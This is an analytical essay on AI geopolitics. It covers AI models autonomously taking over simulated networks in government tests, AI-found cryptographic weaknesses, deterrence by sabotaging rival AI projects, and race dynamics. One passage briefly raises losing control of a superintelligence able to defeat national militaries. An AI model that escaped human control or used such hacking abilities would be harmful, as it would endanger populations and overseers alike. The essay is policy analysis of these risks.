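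Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has long campaigned for settling Mars, argues that tyrannical colonies would fail because nobody would choose to move there. That choice might protect the first settlers, who could compare colonies before they left, but it would do little for people already living in a colony when its government turned bad, or for their children. The UnPopulist's *Oligarchs in Bed with Autocrats Would Kill the Prospects for Liberalism* rejects the optimism its writer shared with Zubrin in the 1990s, because settlers could not easily leave. It cites *A City on Mars*, by Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, which compares future colonies to company towns, with one employer controlling everyone's housing, food and oxygen.

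Crawford proposes that every colony belong from the start to an interplanetary federation that guarantees its people's rights. This would make it hard for local rulers to become tyrants and make the colonies less of a threat to the Earth. He points out that the United States added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian. Distance need not prevent such a federation, since a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

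American history is less encouraging than Crawford suggests. Many of those states allowed slavery, and after abolition Southern states were able to keep most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s because the federal government did not enforce their rights. A federation also needs a central government strong enough to overrule a colony on another planet. If a small group captured that government, it would control far more than any ruler ever has, which is the danger Caplan saw in political union.

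Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), by a self-described adversary, praises most of the scholarship in Deudney's book but finds little support for the prediction that his alternative policies would turn out better. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, observes that Deudney says little about advanced AI. This is a serious gap, because machines could build a Dyson swarm without settlers. With no colonists to oppress or to rebel, the people at risk would be those still on Earth.

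Fenwick also objects that keeping humanity on Earth would itself require coercion. For centuries, some authority would have to inspect every launch site and be ready to stop any rocket carrying forbidden equipment. The people running that authority would be best placed to exempt themselves from the ban.

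## The race for superintelligence and the threat of sabotage

A country could outgrow the rest of the world or capture the Sun's energy only if its rivals did not stop it. Those rivals have spies, hackers and in some cases nuclear weapons, and they can read the same forecasts about superintelligence. Whether they would try to stop it depends partly on how far behind they think they are.

### How large the American lead is

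Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Epoch AI also describes the four-month capability gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026 as roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Reports from the second half of 2026 disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claimed was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the best Chinese model, but cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments against Moonshot's claim. In September the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. Then in November VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của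 Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that new tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than people had estimated. Such surprises may arise because developers can train their models for familiar tests.

The United States also has more funding for its models than China. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's AI Index, American private investment is $285.9 billion and the United States has 50 models to China's 30, although China publishes 41% of the top research papers.

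All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the American government has rejected or pulled back several models. Chinese companies may be holding some back too, though Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launching it. The true gap could therefore be larger than seven months, and Chinese leaders cannot easily find out whether it is.

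AI models can get much better at hacking in that time. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Less than eight months separated the two results, so a rival seven months behind might only just be able to take over the small network.

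The December test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But at $168 per attempt, an attacker could afford to try thousands of real networks and exploit any that were breached.

### A secret weakness in the internet's encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government before they told the public. For several months, two companies and one state knew of weaknesses in the world's communications that apparently nobody else knew about. This is a small, real example of an advantage that people fear on a much larger scale.

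Neither company has named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside experts' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, thinks the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

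Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer takes a public point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times by a special rule, and publishes the result. Anyone who recovered the secret number could impersonate that computer or read messages the number protects. For a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method of recovering it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

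If a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a cluster that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one secret number. With a method that needed 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. The companies seem to be short of a method that fast. VandeHei reports that they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had already done so.

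The first government to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography could read a rival's intercepted messages, including some it had recorded years before. It could also forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. China might be as vulnerable as other countries, because its national standard, SM2, also uses 256-bit elliptic curves. But at two weeks per secret number, one cluster could break only 26 a year, which is enough to spy on a few important targets but not to watch a population. The attack also wouldn't work against networks that use different cryptography. Even reading an enemy's messages is far from enough to defeat him. The Allies read much of Germany's secret traffic in the Second World War and still had to fight their way to Berlin.

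The advantage probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei says Google had made similar but lesser progress. He says the companies and the government talked privately in the summer. If the models that found these weaknesses existed by July 2026, and Chinese models trail them by the four to 14 months that Epoch AI has measured in the past, Chinese researchers would have comparable models between November 2026 and September 2027. They could be quicker now that they know such weaknesses exist. American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work.

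The American government gave up much of the weakness's value as a weapon by warning about it publicly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. That encryption relies on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to it in the first half of 2027. Old recordings and systems that are upgraded slowly will stay exposed for longer.

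Even close allies learned only what Washington chose to share. Britain's cyber agency heard of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid, and referred further questions to the NSA, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Inside the United States, control of AI-powered cryptography research moved quickly from the companies towards the NSA. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October. The agency is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam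 Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as smart and proactive. Keeping the details secret while people repair their systems is sensible. But the NSA would also benefit from reading everyone else's messages in the meantime. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. A president who wanted exclusive use of a more powerful discovery could ask for the same secrecy and give the same reasons.

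### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A country that could break its rivals' encryption would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, for instance by destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. Only a country with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that threat and so have a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power.

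To get a strategic monopoly, a country would have to find or disable nearly all of its rival's hidden weapons. Missile submarines are the hardest to find. AI might combine faint signals from many sensors into what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "transparent ocean". But software can't recognise a submarine that no sensor has picked up, so the attacker would first have to place sensors across a large part of the sea without its rival noticing or removing them. It would also have to keep tracking each submarine. Half an hour after the attacker lost track of it, a submarine moving quietly at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres.

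Missile launchers on lorries are easier to see but move faster. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h can be 20 km away by the time a long-range missile arrives. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, and AI could search the images much faster than people can. But each satellite in low orbit passes over in minutes, so continuous watch would take a very large number of them, which SpaceX could launch more easily than anyone else. The defender could keep launchers in tunnels or build cheap decoys.

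The attacker could instead try to stop the order to fire, by hacking the rival's command system or killing its leaders. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British prime ministers, for example, leave sealed letters aboard the country's submarines that tell commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The attacker couldn't test a cyberattack on the real system without risking discovery.

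Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁴ ≈ 35%.

Even if each target has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Interceptors might stop a few surviving missiles, though they have serious problems too. The chances also aren't independent, because one breakthrough might reveal every submarine, or one mistake might leave them all undetected.

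Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might do these things but do not estimate how likely that is. They also describe a "fog of war machine", an AI that creates elaborate deceptions. A country hiding its launchers could use one, just as a country looking for them could, which supports Fearon's view that countermeasures could preserve deterrence. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought nobody could be confident either way about a superintelligence. The sceptics have the better case for the AI of 2026, since nothing published shows that any model can follow submarines or has made new sensors unnecessary.

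A rival might not wait for proof, though. An attacker would need to be almost certain of success before it struck, but a much lower chance of success could be enough to frighten its target.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fear could keep the peace. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because all states expect this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

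The rivals would have two reasons to act. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everybody, and a state that kept control of one could dominate everybody. The rivals could begin by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that keeping it stable would take care. They recommend several measures:

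- Governments should tell one another in advance which actions would bring which response.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Rivals should be able to see enough of what happens inside data centres to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance.

Their wider strategy includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

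The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A state that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction, but a state whose AI project fails has mainly lost time and money. Let G be what a state gains if its bid succeeds, L what it loses if rivals sabotage it, and s the chance that they do. The bid is unattractive only if

s > G / (G + L).

If success would bring a gain of 100 and being stopped a loss of 20, rivals must have more than an 83% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If the punishment were a nuclear attack with a loss of 1,000, a 9% chance would be enough. The numbers in this example are made up, but the threat of sabotage has to be far more reliable than the threat of nuclear retaliation because the loss is smaller, especially if the prize is rule over the world.

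Sabotage has not been very reliable in the past. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. A company could likewise restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Bombing a data centre would cause a longer delay, but its owner might have other data centres.

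Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but superintelligence might come out of the same laboratories, through the same steps, as next year's commercial chatbot. If China threatened to attack any company that used AI to improve AI, it would be threatening the whole industry, including its own companies. If it waited for clearer evidence, it might be too late. The term "superintelligence" is also becoming less useful as a red line, because the American government now officially calls AI in general "Super Intelligence".

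Hidden progress makes this worse. Satellite images can show a large data centre and the power lines that feed it, but not what the software inside has learned. VandeHei writes that the secret of the cryptographic discoveries "held for months". If an AI had instead found a way to improve itself rapidly, a few months might have been enough for its owner to gain a decisive lead. To find out in time, a rival would have needed spies inside the right company. Each side might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, and retaliate.

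Escalation is the most serious problem. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American soil, whatever the attacker had announced beforehand. Knowing this, Chinese leaders might hesitate until it was too late, and American leaders might gamble on that hesitation. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce deaths from an attack but might also make an attack more tempting.

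There is some historical evidence that states consider such attacks, but less that they carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but they leave out that he wanted to send an ultimatum first. They also write that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States let its rival get the bomb. If leaders believed that a rival could gain a permanent monopoly on AI, they might be frightened enough to attack.

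MAIM might also not be mutual. The country with the best hacking models could damage its rival's projects while using the same models to find and repair weaknesses in its own. Sabotage would then help preserve a lead. China could still threaten to bomb data centres, but its leaders would be more afraid to carry out that threat than any other.

### Why a race might be self-defeating

A country has to ask whether it should try to build superintelligence if rivals might respond with war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that nobody should want to race if they accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and mainly want to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these two assumptions, but people who favour a race already make them.

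Their first reason is the danger of war. If the advantage is decisive, an adversary would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. Misunderstanding the stakes would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and an adversary is unlikely to be unaware of such a large project. If the adversary expects to win, then victory is far from assured.

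The next danger is losing control of the superintelligence. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. They argue that control would be hardest when progress is fast. Racing would also leave less time for safety work.

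Finally, the people who controlled a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. A secret, hurried project would give that power to a few people, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

A country has to avoid all three dangers to win. If it had a 70% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.7³, or about 34%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together than race, and each races only because it expects the other to. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome might be worth to each side, with the American value first.

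| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **The US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by holding back if China holds back, since mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, and by racing if China races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, say 5, and each country would race whatever it expected the other to do.

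Trust matters because a country that holds back while the other races is left behind, the worst outcome, with a value of 1. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q + (1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better if q is more than 50%. If being left behind is worth −4 instead, the United States has to be about 86% sure that China will hold back. Inspections could raise q, which is why Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that each side can verify.

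The argument applies to a leader who holds both assumptions and takes all three dangers seriously. A leader who thinks that control will be easy and that China is bluffing would place a higher value on being the only one to race, and would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. The third danger, extreme concentration of power, would be a disaster for most Americans, but a president who expected to hold that power might count it as a benefit, and the Chinese Communist Party has no democracy to lose. A race could therefore appeal to the leaders of both countries even if it were against the interests of their populations.

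Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots to the public, and the cryptographic weaknesses came to light while two of them were testing new models. Inspectors would need to see inside these companies, where they could also learn how to build the models. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem with closed borders, but inspectors could at least recognise what a uranium plant was for.

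### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei thinks democracies should try to stay ahead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of them secure the supply of chips, keep chips from their adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to give up competing. He called this outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal.

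The best argument for this is that somebody may build superintelligence whatever the democracies do. China's leaders already use AI against their own people, and no court or election could stop them from using it against others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei added that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to develop AI more carefully. That buffer is now about seven months for released models. An American company that delayed each new model by seven months for safety tests would use up the whole buffer.

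Katzke and Futerman reply that Amodei's plan gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. His offer to share the benefits might reassure small countries, but a nuclear power would have to trust the coalition to keep its promises once no one could force it to. Russia and China are also unlikely to want the balance of power of 1991 made permanent.

A democracy's military lead, like the orbital weapons Dolman wanted, would pass to every later government, democratic or not, and Amodei worries about what even the leaders of democracies might do with AI. A democratic lead is better than a Chinese one mainly while courts, legislatures and elections can control the people who hold it. Anyone who wants the lead should therefore want those controls in place first, even though a race leaves no time to build them.

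The race for the best model may also be the wrong thing to focus on. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence as AGI develops. It considers several mechanisms, which allows for mixed results, such as the United States having the best models while China leads in industry. Katzke and Futerman accept that countries might gain more from spreading AGI through their economies than from inventing it. In that case neither country would be likely to get a decisive military advantage, and much of the reason for racing, or for bombing data centres, would disappear.

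### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

Chinese officials present AI as something countries should develop together. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This position suits China, which is behind and wants chips that Washington won't sell it, but it may also be sincere. In September 2026 the Associated Press observed that the US and Chinese governments had kept pushing for more powerful models even as they voiced concern about them.

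The two countries have at least begun to talk. After a summit that September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

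Bessent's version would go further than the promise that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even that narrower promise makes an accidental nuclear war less likely. The incident channel could also let officials ask what had happened before they assumed sabotage, for example if a Chinese training run failed or an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake.

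But the two governments have announced nothing that limits how capable their models may become or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. China would still have to rely on its spies to find out whether an American company was close to superintelligence.
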